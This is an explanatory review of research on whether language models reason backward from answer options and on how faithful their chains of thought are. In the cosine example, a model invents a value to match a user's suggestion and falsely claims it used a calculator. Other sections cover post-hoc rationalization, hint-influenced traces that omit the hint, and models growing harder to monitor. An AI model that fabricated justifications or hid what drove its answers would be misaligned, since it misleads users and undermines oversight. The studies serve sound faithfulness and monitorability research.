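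Góral and colleagues also found that base models often did better than versions trained to follow instructions or to match human preferences. They suggest that this training can weaken a model's critical judgement. But a base model may be worse at following the instruction to write A or B. If it continues the text with the correct sum instead, it gets full credit without judging the options. The pattern has exceptions. A DeepSeek mathematics model succeeded 92% of the time as a base model, 12% after instruction training and 100% after further training on preferences.

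The researchers gave a similar test to 50 people, who each answered 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no right answer. On average, people spotted 2.02 of the 3 faulty questions, and 14 people spotted none. The paper says that over 80% of participants struggled, but this doesn't fit its other figures. The 36 people who spotted any faulty questions spotted 101 in total, out of a possible 108, so at most 7 of them missed any. At least 29 people, or 58% of participants, therefore spotted all three.

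### When removing the options helps

In the theory-of-mind study, the options seem to have hurt reasoning models' performance even though one option was always correct. The study used the HiToM benchmark, in which people move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The easiest questions ask where the object really is. The hardest involve four levels of belief, asking where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

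*To Think or Not To Think* compared scores with and without the options. Its printed examples have 15 options, and the last column uses 15 in the option-gain formula.

| Model | With options | Without options | Option gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.549 | 0.691 | −16 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.481 | 0.629 | −17 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0.557 | 0.510 | +1 |

The researchers argue that non-reasoning models depend heavily on the options and do worse without them. For Qwen3-8B, blind guessing is enough to explain most of the drop. A model that answers 51% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses among 15 options on the rest, would score about 54%, close to the 55.7% Qwen3-8B achieved.

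The losses of the two reasoning models need another explanation, and the researchers blame the superficial search for support that they saw in the models' traces. The option lists also add irrelevant candidates. In one printed story, a green pepper passes through three containers, but the list has 15. A model without the list has only the three containers to consider.

The test's output limit may account for part of the effect. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may be responses that were cut off before giving an answer. If a list of 15 containers makes a model write more, removing the list would let more responses finish and raise the score, even if the options had never misled the model.

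One of the study's experiments fits this explanation. The researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer at once, with the options still shown. Its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, above the 0.629 it scored without options. The model could therefore do well when shown the options, as long as it stopped reasoning in time to answer.

But the early stop may have helped for a different reason. The researchers believe that long reasoning leads models to abandon correct answers on complex questions. They found that OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. A tight output limit could also produce this pattern if it applied to o3's hidden reasoning. Repeating the test with a much higher limit, and counting the unfinished responses with and without options, would help distinguish these explanations. The study's remedy of letting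 a model think before it sees the options doesn't show which is right, because it also cuts long reasoning short.

### The same mistakes without options

Models also make false assumptions when they have no answer options to work backward from. Some of the clearest examples come from STEER-ME's questions on deadweight loss, the value a market loses when a monopolist sells less than competing firms would. When supply and demand are straight lines, the loss is the area of a triangle.

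Suppose buyers will pay a price of 70 − Q for the last of Q items, and making one more item costs 10 + 2Q. With competing firms, price equals this marginal cost, so 70 − Q = 10 + 2Q. They sell 20 items at a price of 50. A monopolist has to lower its price on every item to sell one more, so its extra revenue is only 70 − 2Q. Setting this equal to 10 + 2Q gives 15 items, at a price of 55. The marginal cost at that point is 40. The deadweight loss is half the gap between price and marginal cost, times the number of lost sales:

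½ × (55 − 40) × (20 − 15) = 37.5

Raman and colleagues gave models free-response questions of this kind. Several models assumed that every item costs the same to make, and many of them used the slope of the supply curve as that cost. In the example, each item would then cost 2 to make, the monopolist would sell 34 items, more than the 20 that competing firms sell, and the calculated loss would be 578.

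Another common error was using the wrong side for the triangle. A model might take the gap between the monopoly and competitive prices, which is 5, and get a loss of 12.5. Nearly 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses used one particular wrong formula. GPT-4o more often combined a wrong formula with a mistake about marginal cost.

The researchers identified these errors by calculating the answer each would produce and checking whether a model's answer came within about 2% of it. This could occasionally mislabel a response, since two different mistakes can lead to similar numbers. But the models weren't shown any options, so the errors can't have come from trying to match a listed answer.

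Questions about spreading spending over time produced similar results. In 36.2% of its incorrect free responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated two years of future income as if it all arrived after one year. In another 11.0%, it used a formula that leaves out the person's risk aversion, although the question specified it. GPT-4o made the second mistake in 42.7% of its incorrect responses.

A false assumption that leads to a listed distractor is not enough to show that a model worked backward from the options. Models make the assumptions above even when they see no options, and test designers often choose distractors to match common mistakes.

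### A comparison that would show the cause

To find out whether the options cause a false assumption, researchers would need to change the options and leave everything else alone. For the monopoly question, they could run the same model many times in each of three conditions:

- no options
- a list that includes 37.5, 578 and two other numbers
- the same list with 578 replaced by a number that no common mistake produces

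They would then count how often the model treats marginal cost as constant. If it does so in about 30% of runs in all three conditions, the options are not responsible. If the rate is 30% both without options and with the neutral list, but 50% when 578 is listed, seeing 578 makes the mistake more common. Even then, they could not tell from a single trace whether the model would have made the mistake in that run without seeing 578.

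Repeating all this with 37.5 removed from the options would test whether the model assumes that one of them must be right. If it makes the mistake much more often when the correct answer is missing, it is probably adjusting its reasoning to fit the remaining options.

The comparison should count the mistakes that options prevent as well as those they cause. The list seems to have prevented one in the bedding question, and it could also help a model catch an absurd deadweight loss. Each condition needs the same high output limit, and whoever labels the mistakes shouldn't know which list the model was given.

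Counting mistakes in traces is limited because a trace may leave out what determined the answer. Studies test how often this happens by planting hints in questions. Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model by changing its internal state to push it toward an answer and checking whether its reasoning shifts toward that answer too.

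## What happens inside a model that works toward a given answer?

Some researchers study the calculations inside a model instead of its written trace. A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Each layer of the model updates these numbers, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's activation after the last layer determines what the model writes next.

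A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read one fact from an activation. For example, they might record activations for thousands of questions, note which option the model chose, and train the probe to predict that choice from the activations. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain the information. The model may still not use it, just as a car's speedometer shows its speed but doesn't control it.

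*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two prompts with different answers, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. *Steering* is similar, but researchers push the activations in a chosen direction instead of copying them.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

The most detailed studies cover the simplest case, in which the model replies with a letter and no chain of thought. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) examined three small models from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, using MMLU, HellaSwag and their own task, Colors. A typical Colors question states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Because the question includes the answer, the model only has to find the right letter.

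The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly whether the right answer was at A or B. While the model processed the A version, they replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from the B version. In Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, replacements before layer 24 did not change the answer on Colors, but at layer 24 the answer switched to B. The choice of option evidently reaches the last token around that layer, and the researchers traced the effect to a single attention head. Layer 24 also mattered most on HellaSwag, where the model can't copy the answer from the question text.

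Olmo selects the letter itself slightly later. When the team converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word, the probability of the right letter rose mainly at layers 26 and 29. When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the given labels.

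A model also has to learn to handle letters. Olmo's accuracy on Colors rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at the tokens before the answer letter, where a model might already make its choice. They studied Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion) on 2,365 school science questions and 100 colour questions. They trained probes at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probes worked well from the middle layers onward. Without retraining, they identified the right option in every colour question.

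After the last option, another probe could identify the winning option. To find out whether the model represented that option by its letter or by its place in the list, the researchers shuffled the letters and left the texts in order. If the third option was right but now had the letter A, the probe could recover only "third" just after the list and only "A" just before the answer. The model seems to choose an option first and look up its letter afterward.

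Patching gave a less tidy result. The researchers measured how much of the original answer a patch restored:

(patched score − unpatched score) / (original score − unpatched score)

Each score measures how far the patch restored the model's preference for the letter that was right in the original prompt, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Patching the winner's identity just after the list gave a score close to 0. The score rose sharply only when the patch was made at the last token before the letter. So a probe can read the winner early, but changing what it reads there barely affects the answer.

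The information after each separate option seems to matter more. For example, "white" might be the right answer in two prompts, at A in one and at B in the other. Wong and colleagues copied only the part of the activation that the probe uses to judge correctness. Copying it from A to A and from B to B moved the correctness signal away from "white" and restored 75–87% of the original preference in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen. Copying it from "white" to "white" restored nothing or almost nothing. They take this difference as a sign that the copied part of the activation is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that "white" is right in both prompts, so its correctness signal was already strong and the copy changed little.

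A model that rates each option as it reads the list may be testing the options, or it may have worked out the answer from the stem and then recognised it in the list. The ratings would be the same in either case. In the colour task, the second explanation is almost certainly right. For harder questions, researchers could train a probe at the end of the stem, before the first option appears. If the probe could recover the answer there, the model would probably have derived it without the options.

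A model trained to predict text from right to left can score a question from its answer. *Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used such models to rank options by how probable the question is given each one. The reversed model beat an ordinary model trained on the same data on 4 of 11 benchmarks. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 48.4% on OpenbookQA, a science benchmark, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary model, but only 49.2% on HellaSwag, compared with 71.6%. Working from answer to question can help on some tasks, but these results don't show whether ordinary models do anything similar.

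### Working back from a suggested answer

The clearest internal evidence of backward chaining comes from a calculation without any answer options. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that makes the product 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.

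The researchers traced this result with an *attribution graph*, a map of which internal signals caused a particular output. To draw one, they replace part of the model with a substitute built from millions of *features*. A feature is a signal that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or the number 5. They then calculate how strongly the active features contribute to one another and to the next token.

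As a simpler example, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the real model, it answered "Sacramento".

The graph for the cosine problem contains these steps:

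1. The user's suggestion activates features for 4.
2. The question, and the model's own words about multiplying by 5, activate features for 5.
3. The features for 5 activate features for dividing by 5.
4. Together with the features for 4, these activate features for the result of 4 ÷ 5, which is 0.8.
5. Those features promote the digit 8 in the model's response.

The model started from 5c = 4 and solved for the cosine, c, instead of calculating c first and then 5c. But its written working presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine.

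The researchers tested the graph by suppressing its features in the real model. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number.

When the model needed the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, it worked forward from the square root of 64 to the right answer, whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it falsely claimed to have used a calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. These examples fit the idea that a model works backward when it can't work forward, but two problems are too few to establish a rule.

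Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The substitute model is also an imperfect copy of the original. The graphs take the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to the user's number.

Given a list of options, the model would have to pick one before it could work backward from it. Suppose the user had offered 1, 3, 4 and 7 as possible answers. Dividing each by 5 gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4. No cosine can exceed 1, so the model could rule out 7, but it would need some other reason to choose among the remaining three, which would look equally plausible. A user who suggests one answer removes this difficulty by giving the model a single target and endorsing it.

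If the list of options includes the right answer, a rough estimate of the cosine might be enough to pick it. The cosine case shows that a model can work backward from a given answer to an intermediate value, but it doesn't show how a model would choose which of several answers to work from.

### Does the model settle on an answer before it reasons?

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its activations before the chain of thought. Its probes use the direction given by the difference between the average activation before one answer and the average before another. A new activation's position along that direction predicts the answer. Steering the model along the same direction could change its answer.

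When steering led to a wrong answer, the reasoning went wrong in different ways. Suppose the question is whether a penguin can fly over a house, and steering pushes the model toward "yes". It might write:

- "Penguins are strong fliers, so yes." The premise is false, but the conclusion follows from it. The paper calls this *confabulation*.
- "Penguins cannot fly, so yes." The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. This is *non-entailment*.
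- "Penguins have no wings, so yes." The premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. The paper calls this *hallucination*, and it was also common.

Confabulation looks like post-hoc justification, in which the model settles on an answer and then invents a fact to support it. But steering might instead have changed what the model represents about penguins, so that the false fact led to the answer. The paper argues that its probes detect concepts relevant to the task, not a dedicated signal for the answer, so this explanation remains possible. Non-entailment is harder to explain this way because the model still states the fact correctly.

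In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to real multiple-choice questions, each pointing to one option. A hint might be an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag naming the correct choice. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Even before the chain of thought began, a probe could predict fairly well whether the model would switch its answer to match the hint.

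The same study tracked the hint through chains of thought that never mentioned it. A probe could recover the hinted option at the beginning, did little better than chance in the middle, and succeeded again near the end, when its accuracy was above 86% in every setting for the Qwen and Gemma models. Accuracy was high even when the model had rejected the hint, so a probe can recover a hint that did not necessarily influence the answer. The weak signal in the middle is also ambiguous, because the hint stays in the prompt and attention heads can retrieve it at any point.

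*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the kind of hint affects when a planted answer becomes likely. It examined traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that ended in a planted wrong answer but did not mention the hint. The probability of the planted answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the trace when the hint was misleading evidence, and 72% of the way through when the hint was just an answer. Without comparable traces from unhinted questions, however, the late rise could just reflect when models normally commit to an answer.

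Answer options are more like a bare answer than like evidence. If they work the way a bare answer does, they may influence the model's final choice more than they influence its early reasoning. That would fit the video agents in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure*, which gained most of the benefit of the options when they saw them only at the last step. GPT-4o's work on the bedding question would be a counterexample, because the options seem to have changed its method.

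### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to interrupt its reasoning. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately. They tested five open reasoning models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The models had the answer options throughout.

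Without the trace, the models scored 31–42% on GPQA Diamond, and with the full trace they scored 49–73%. On MMLU-Pro, the range rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace. Every model gained at least 18 points on each benchmark, so its answer must have changed on at least 18% of the questions. A readable early preference therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

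To check that the content of the trace was responsible, the researchers replaced it with other text of the same length. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with no trace.

| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

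The trace's content clearly matters, but this test can't show what kind of reasoning it reflects. Accuracy would rise whether the trace solves the problem from the stem or substitutes each option into an equation. Running the same test with the options hidden until the cut would help distinguish the two.

Models sometimes answered correctly without a reasoning trace but incorrectly after one. This happened for 7–11% of answers on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro. Models also grew more confident whether they were right or wrong, so growing confidence in an option is not a sign that it is correct.

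Early answers are often poor guesses that the model later abandons. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 got 55.8% of questions in a Chinese character-counting task right when it answered directly, and 99.2% after reasoning. Its reasoning traces averaged 557 tokens when its direct answers were closer to its reasoned result and 736 when they were further away. The paper argues that the conflict between the two answers makes the model reason for longer. But harder questions could cause both the bad guesses and the long traces, and these averages alone can't rule that out.

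Reasoning can also entrench a bad guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on factual questions without answer options. The model's wrong final answers first appeared, on average, 46% of the way through the trace at low reasoning effort and 17% at high effort. The model often made up details to support these answers. But the percentages exaggerate the shift because traces are longer at high effort. A guess at the 100th token is 50% of the way through a 200-token trace but 10% of the way through a 1,000-token one.

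### Does longer reasoning increase position bias?

If a model tries to support whichever option it noticed first, writing a chain of thought could strengthen its preference for options in certain positions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found some evidence of this in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table shows the paper's estimates of position bias, where 0 means no bias and the sign gives the direction.

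| Model | Without a chain of thought | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

The bias grew in all four models, although Qwen's changed direction. The paper suggests that the models may be rationalizing a preference for a position. The questions asked for choices that reveal economic preferences, such as attitudes to risk, so there was no correct answer to derive. On a mathematics question, reasoning could give a model a good reason to choose an option outside the position it usually favours.

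*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of information among several documents affected reasoning models less than others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several human-like biases in four model families and found no reliable difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Finding a fact in a document is a different task from choosing among options, which may explain the disagreement.

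None of these comparisons shows that bias grows as reasoning continues. Comparing short traces with long ones would not show this either, because the model itself determines how long it reasons. *Value Leakage* (2026) illustrates this problem using estimation questions where a model's own values can influence its answers. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer traces were associated with less bias on 8 of 9 questions. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavoured, so trace length was partly a result of that estimate. A better test would stop the same trace at several points, with the options in different orders, and measure the bias at each point.

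Interrupting a trace can itself bias the model toward a letter. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped when they included the last tenth of its trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had used a formatting command for boxed answers, which pushed it toward A when it had to answer with a single letter. A preference for A at the end of a long trace may therefore have nothing to do with the reasoning.

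### Tracing an ordinary question

Together, these findings make backward chaining on ordinary questions plausible, because models rate options as they read them, can keep track of a favoured answer, and can calculate backward from a number. But none of the studies shows a model doing all this with an unmarked option list. The research on choosing letters uses ordinary lists but doesn't include written reasoning, and the cosine case has no option list. The studies of hints include both a list and written reasoning, but the hint singles out one option, unlike in an ordinary test.

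The wallet question, with its options of 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09, would make a good test. Researchers could let a model begin its working, then replace the activations for 0.44 with those for another number. If the model were deriving the answer from the stem, its equations and intermediate values should stay the same until it chose an option. If it were testing the options, it should start evaluating the new number. If it were adjusting its working to reach a favoured option, its intermediate values should shift to produce the new number.

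Such an experiment would be difficult with a reasoning model, because an attribution graph explains one output token and a trace can contain thousands. Researchers would have to choose which steps to examine, perhaps those where the trace introduces a value that doesn't follow from the previous line. They would also need larger models, because Raman and colleagues found the large gains from answer options mainly in models with more than about 50 billion parameters. Wiegreffe's team, Wong's team, and Mirtaheri and Belkin all studied models with at most 8 billion.

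## Can option use be detected in the chain of thought?

Many people who use a model can read its chain of thought, but few can examine its activations. How much they learn from the chain of thought depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer. A model may test the options openly, write an apparent derivation that was shaped by the options, or give an answer with almost no visible reasoning.

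### Traces that test the options openly

Option use is easiest to spot when the model openly tests the options. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, the traces show the model jumping from option to option. A trace can also show the model reasoning backward from a single answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) told a Gemini reasoning model that a professor favoured one option, and the model proposed to "work backward from the professor's answer".

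A reader can't tell from such a trace whether the model needed the options. The model may have already worked out the answer and substituted it as a check. The trace may also leave out the deciding step. For example, GPT-4o's response to the wallet question contained none of the profits it supposedly compared.

Trying out numbers isn't proof of option use either, since the students in the SAT study did it almost as often without options. Option use is more likely when the numbers exactly match the listed options. Someone choosing trial values for the wallet question might start with 0.5 or 1, but probably not with 0.09 and 1.1.

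### Traces that read like derivations

In the bedding question, the options seem to have led GPT-4o to multiply by the number of buyers. That step is correct and necessary, so a reader has no reason to question it. The only visible sign that GPT-4o used the options was its final total, which matched a listed option instead of its own sum.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging single traces, separates two problems that this example combines. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. A careful reader can often find a broken connection by checking the logic, but post-hoc reasoning is harder to catch because every step may be valid.

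Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for breaks in the reasoning of solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They gave six models 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the correct responses. A judge model flagged steps that were plainly illogical but presented as sound, and the researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

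In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1 and tried one combination of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n above 1. The final answer, n = 1, is right, but the response contains no such examination.

These problems had no options, so a leap like this doesn't prove that a model took its answer from a list. But a model that did so could leave the same kind of gap, and a reader would have to follow the mathematics to notice it. Models can help find such gaps. When Arcuschin and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their own responses afresh, both classified the flagged steps as clearly illogical.

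Some misleading traces contain no obvious gap. Arcuschin and colleagues also asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared. Asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. With the places swapped, the correct answer is "yes", but the model still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs.

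In one trace for the first question, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. In a trace for the second question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader could find either trace reasonable on its own and would see the inconsistency only by comparing them.

The researchers found this kind of inconsistency in 13.5% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. They acknowledge that word order might affect which facts a model recalls, in which case the model would not be justifying an answer it had already chosen. But in a median of 18% of the inconsistent pairs, models changed their argument without changing the facts, which a difference in recall can't explain.

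### Answers with little visible reasoning

If a model answers with only a letter, a reader can't tell how it chose that answer. On the judges' exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could exploit the options while giving only a letter. When Ovcharov turned on extended thinking, the model used only 59 of the 2,000 tokens allowed, and its score without the question stem did not change.

Missing work used to suggest that a model had guessed or taken a shortcut, at least on hard problems, but that inference is getting weaker. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, without writing out any work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student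 about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

A strong student might finish the bedding question in a few minutes. A model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities could plausibly derive the answer, or test all four options, without writing out any reasoning. An answer given without reasoning is therefore not evidence that the model used either method.

The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a written chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. It also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces.

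A model may also write a long trace after doing the reasoning that determined its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) looked for this by interrupting traces, much as Ballon and colleagues later did, and treated whatever came after the answer stopped changing as probably post-hoc. But the paper notes that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model might solve an equation silently and then describe accurately how it did so. The test can show when the answer stopped changing, but not whether the model got it from the stem or the options.

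### How reliably can people label strategies?

The strategy labels in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, such as recalling a fact or relying on a shallow cue, come from people reading traces. One researcher developed the labels from 180 traces, and a second independently labelled 20 of those traces. They agreed 93% of the time. This figure presumably counts individual labels, since agreement on 18 of 20 whole traces would be 90% and on 19 would be 95%.

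Some agreement happens by chance, especially when most labels are rare. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each strategy appeared in a fifth of the traces, two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, so 93% agreement would give a kappa of (0.93 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.78. That would be good, but 20 traces are a small sample. Two readers can also agree about what a trace describes and both be wrong about what determined the answer.

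The researchers therefore checked the faithfulness of the traces in three ways:

- They compared answers with and without reasoning. Most models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
- They had GPT-5 guess which option a model had chosen from its trace. It was right more than 90% of the time.
- They altered the options in 42 questions that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right answer or making it false. The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

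A faithful trace would produce all of these results, but so could other kinds of trace. In the first check, an unchanged answer counts in the traces' favour, but *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers often read it as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, because the trace made no difference to the outcome.

GPT-5's success shows that the traces support the chosen answers, but a persuasive justification for an answer the model had already chosen would support it just as well. GPT-5 could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones using the traces.

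The altered questions are the best of the three checks because the researchers knew what they had changed. But a duplicated answer is easy to notice, while the size of the numbers in a list can influence a solver without being noticed. Even a perfect record in 42 independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

The researchers call the traces "soft evidence", meaning they suggest how models might succeed but don't prove it. The checks cover only traces that models wrote without seeing the question, so they can't show how faithful a trace is when the model has both the question and the options.

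### What planted hints reveal

To test whether a trace reports an influence, researchers need to know that the influence was present, so they usually plant one. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer attributed to an authority, or example questions whose right answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the traces did not mention them.

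In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models on MMLU and GPQA questions to which they had added six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. They asked each MMLU question with and without a cue and kept the cases where the model switched to the option the cue suggested. They used a judge model to check whether the chain of thought described the cue's effect. Merely repeating the cue did not count. When the cue was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its effect in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

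How often models described a cue's effect depended heavily on the kind of cue. DeepSeek-R1 did so 25% of the time when a black square marked the suggested option, but only 6% of the time when the suggestion was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Some of the answer changes that the models didn't attribute to a cue may have come from randomness or small changes in wording, which changed 1–5% of answers. The cues typically changed 10–30%.

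Young repeated Chen's design with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers, according to a strict judge's labels.

Implicit influences seem to be harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), a judge model detected an answer-position pattern in only about 5% of the multiple-choice answers that the pattern had shifted, for six of seven models. The judge agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time.

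A July 2026 replication with thirty models separated correct hints from incorrect ones. It counted a trace as faithful only if it both mentioned the hint and relied on it. By this measure, every model was more faithful when it followed an incorrect hint than when it followed a correct one, by a median of 34 points.

Part of this difference came from models solving questions unaided. The replication counted a correct hint only when the model had got the question wrong without it, but a model may succeed on a second attempt by luck or better reasoning. In that case, the hint had no influence that could appear in the trace. To correct for this, the researchers ran those questions five times without hints and dropped the about 41% that the model answered correctly at least once. The median difference fell to 19 points but remained in all thirty models.

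A list of options normally includes the right answer, so it resembles a correct hint more than an incorrect one. If models are less likely to report influences that help them, readers may miss many cases where the options helped. But a correct answer makes it easier to write a sound derivation, and the judge may then not be able to tell whether the model relied on the hint.

The length of a trace is not a reliable sign of option use. Young reports that Chen's team found unfaithful traces to be longer than faithful ones. In a small experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, however, putting a black square beside the right answer to a single question made the trace about 40% shorter. The model gave the same answer with and without the square, and never mentioned it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' much larger set of yes-or-no pairs, length had almost no correlation with inconsistency (r = 0.009).

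### When judges disagree

The percentages from hint studies also depend on the method used to judge the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces from the 12 open models. A search for telltale phrases classified 74.4% as faithful. Having a panel of three judge models review the traces the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, judged 69.7% to be faithful.

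The table compares the search plus panel with the stricter judge.

| Planted hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| An answer in leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

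For the user's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of traces. They would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, since the panel classified nearly all the traces as faithful and Sonnet about half. Their kappa is therefore only (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or 0.06. Nearly all the disagreements were over traces that mentioned the user's opinion but that Sonnet did not classify as relying on it.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search plus panel and seventh with Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, while Chen's team had reported 39%. The studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

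This matters for detecting option use because a model has to refer to the options to choose one, so nearly any trace can mention them. A reader therefore has to judge whether the answer depended on the options, and these methods disagreed most on that kind of judgement.

### Why options are not hints

A chain of thought that doesn't mention using the answer options is not evidence of concealment, because the options are part of the question. A student who substitutes the listed values and writes "x = 4" conceals nothing by not saying that the values came from the list. A planted hint is different because it has no legitimate role in solving the problem. If a professor's opinion changes the model's answer and the model gives only scientific reasons, the chain of thought omits something the reader would want to know.

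Hints are also easier to remove than answer options. Removing a hint such as the professor's opinion doesn't change the question, whereas removing the options also prevents guessing and can leave the question unclear.

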